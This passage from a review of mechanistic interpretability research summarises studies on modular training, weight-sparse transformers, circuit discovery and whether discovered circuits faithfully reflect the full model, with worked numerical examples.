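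Drawings are of little use for large networks, where programs have to search for circuits, subsets of a network's parts that suffice for a given behaviour. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the method makes this search easier on one small network that read handwritten digits. To find a circuit for detecting circles, the program ran the network on an 8, then on a 3. It copied neuron values from the first run into the second, one at a time, and kept the neurons that brought the output closest to the output for the 8.

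Circuits from modular training reproduced the full network better than circuits from an ordinary dense network, with an average gap in output scores of 1.27 compared with 8.94. Much of this gain came from penalising large weights regardless of length, which alone reduced the gap to 2.34. In a second task, detecting straight lines, this penalty did about as well as the full method (1.38 compared with 1.33). The search was at most 2.3 percent faster than in the dense network, and the swaps increased training memory by about half.

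Nainani did not check whether the circuits helped anyone predict or change the network's behaviour. The name "circle detection" is a guess, since a circuit that tells 8 from 3 could rely on any difference between the two digits. Nainani warns that compressing a network into fewer neurons could make each neuron more polysemantic.

### A penalty on connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, assigned neurons to clusters in advance and trained the network to keep its weights inside them. Their score for a layer is the share of squared weight that stays within clusters:

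*C* = (sum of *W*² inside clusters) / (sum of all *W*²)

Suppose each of two clusters has one input neuron and one output neuron, with weights of 3 inside the clusters and 1 between them. Then *C* = (9 + 9) / (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. Training minimises the prediction error minus λ · *C*, so it rewards a high *C*. The researchers assigned neurons to clusters arbitrarily, because choosing the clusters with an algorithm gave a slightly better start but no advantage by the end of training. In ordinary networks, the best division into two clusters scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

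The researchers tried the method on small image classifiers, a small transformer that learned modular addition, and the language model GPT-2 small, which they trained further on Wikipedia text. They report no loss in overall performance on these tasks. The transformer solved modular addition completely with almost no weight between clusters. To measure the circuit for each class in the image classifier, they used a program to remove every connection the class did not need. On CIFAR-10, these circuits had on average 61 percent more parameters in ordinary networks than in clustered ones.

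Golechha and colleagues also reported that clusters specialised in particular classes, and that one cluster seemed both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. A later version of the paper, with a new title, dropped the claim of specialisation. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, summarises the paper's result as smaller circuits in clusters that were no more specialised by class. Claims of specialisation need a comparison with an ordinary network, because any arbitrary division of a network will show some dependence on classes. Rossigneux and Haroun found such a dependence when they ablated quarters of an ordinary layer.

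The language-model test has a similar weakness. The researchers ran each of the four clusters alone and counted how many failed on each text sample. All four failed on about 30 percent of samples in the ordinary model and on about 1 percent in the clustered model. But when only one cluster fails on a sample, each of the other three succeeds alone, so the clusters may be duplicating each other's work rather than specialising.

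### Neurons that compete

Other training methods leave the weights alone and change how neurons respond. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) replaced the activation function in a transformer's feed-forward layers with one that multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight within the layer:

output = *x* · softmax(*x*)

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a feature uses only the first, with values (4, 0, 0, 0), the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If a feature of the same overall strength uses all four, with values (2, 2, 2, 2), the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of the input's size. The layer therefore shrinks features spread over many neurons much more than features that have their own neuron.

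*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the result as a larger share of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept, with no loss in language modelling. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues also found signs that the change had hidden other features. The design rescales the layer's output after the activation function, which can restore a faint pattern such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to its original size. The model could then use features that a person would overlook when reading the most active neurons. So a larger share of readable neurons doesn't show that a person can read more of what the layer computes.

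### Transformers with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took separation much further. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

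The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to compare circuits, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task well with every other part frozen at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from the full model severely reduced performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

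The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list of ten tokens has one opening bracket and averages 0.1, so the model closes it with one bracket. A nested list of ten tokens has two and averages 0.2, so the model closes it with two. But in a nested list of 20 tokens the average falls to 0.1, so the model will probably use one bracket by mistake.

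Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. They also caused errors in the sparse model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. The small circuit let them predict these errors before seeing them, which is much stronger evidence of understanding than the circuit's size.

They also used a sparse model to edit a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the activations of the two models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. A second edit, which made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. They picked both signals by hand.

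The three circuits studied closely were among the simplest, and each took about a day of work. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other jobs. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The gated designs need far less. Monet, for example, scored within a point of a dense model of similar size after training on the same amount of text.

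### Whether the circuit is the one the model uses

A search that tries many combinations of parts may find a small circuit that does the task differently from the full model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

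Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to output "is" instead of "he" after a man's name and "when" instead of "she" after a woman's name. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95 percent accuracy, while the sensible version of the task needed about 10. A small circuit with a low error is therefore weak evidence that the model itself performs the task.

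Another test measured whether a circuit predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. The prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the correct next word, "him" or "her", matched the gender of the first name. During the search, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could find the answer by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second. The full model was right on 81 percent of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of the resulting circuits got almost every same-gender prompt wrong, so a person relying on one of them would have predicted the wrong behaviour for the full model.

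Part of the problem is LayerNorm, a step in transformers that divides activations by their overall size. When the search removes most of a model's parts, the activations shrink, and LayerNorm then amplifies the few that remain. Holding LayerNorm's scale fixed led to much larger circuits but did not always make them behave more like the full model. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori's search also set the removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori thinks using averages may give more faithful circuits.

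Zhang controlled for these problems when comparing dense and pruned versions of a vision transformer, which classifies images. The search had to find circuits that reproduced each model's own decisions, LayerNorm could not amplify the remaining parts, and Zhang compared circuits only when they matched their models equally well. Removing 90 percent of the weights after training made the model much more modular than its shuffled copies, and the gap between their normalised cuts grew from 0.27 to 1.03. But the circuits for individual classes did not shrink. They contained 15.0 percent of the model's parts before pruning and about 15.8 percent after.

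A circuit can still be useful for repairs. Zhang pruned 70 percent of the weights, without further training, and then restored only those in the circuit for one class. Zhang had found these circuits in the ordinary dense model before pruning, so the repair did not use the more modular weights. With the better of two pruning methods, it reversed 93 percent of the damage to the classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42 percent. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92 to 48 percent after pruning and returned to 92 percent after the repair.

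These results concern pruning after training, but Zhang suggests that a network may organise its computation differently if it is sparse during training. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested individual weights in models trained this way. They set each weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for where the weight matters.

The test then removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and afterwards only where it applies. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the prediction error by 0.010. If the error rises by only 0.002 when the weight is kept where the rule applies, the rule recovers 80 percent of the weight's effect. If the error rises by 0.009 when the weight is kept only in all other places, those places account for 10 percent. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75 percent of the effect,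 the other places account for at most 25 percent, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

On new text, rules passed reliably for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one of the OpenAI models and for 9.6 percent in a sparse model trained on stories. The rate was 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same design as the story model, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training therefore made it much more common that a person could predict when a weight matters. Even in the sparse models, though, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no short rule that passed reliably, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight contributes.

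Gao and colleagues suggest combining sparse weights with a gate that runs only a few experts on each token. The model could then have more nonzero weights without mixing unrelated computations, because most of those weights would be unused on any given token. Gao and colleagues also expect such a mixture of experts to run more efficiently than their current models.
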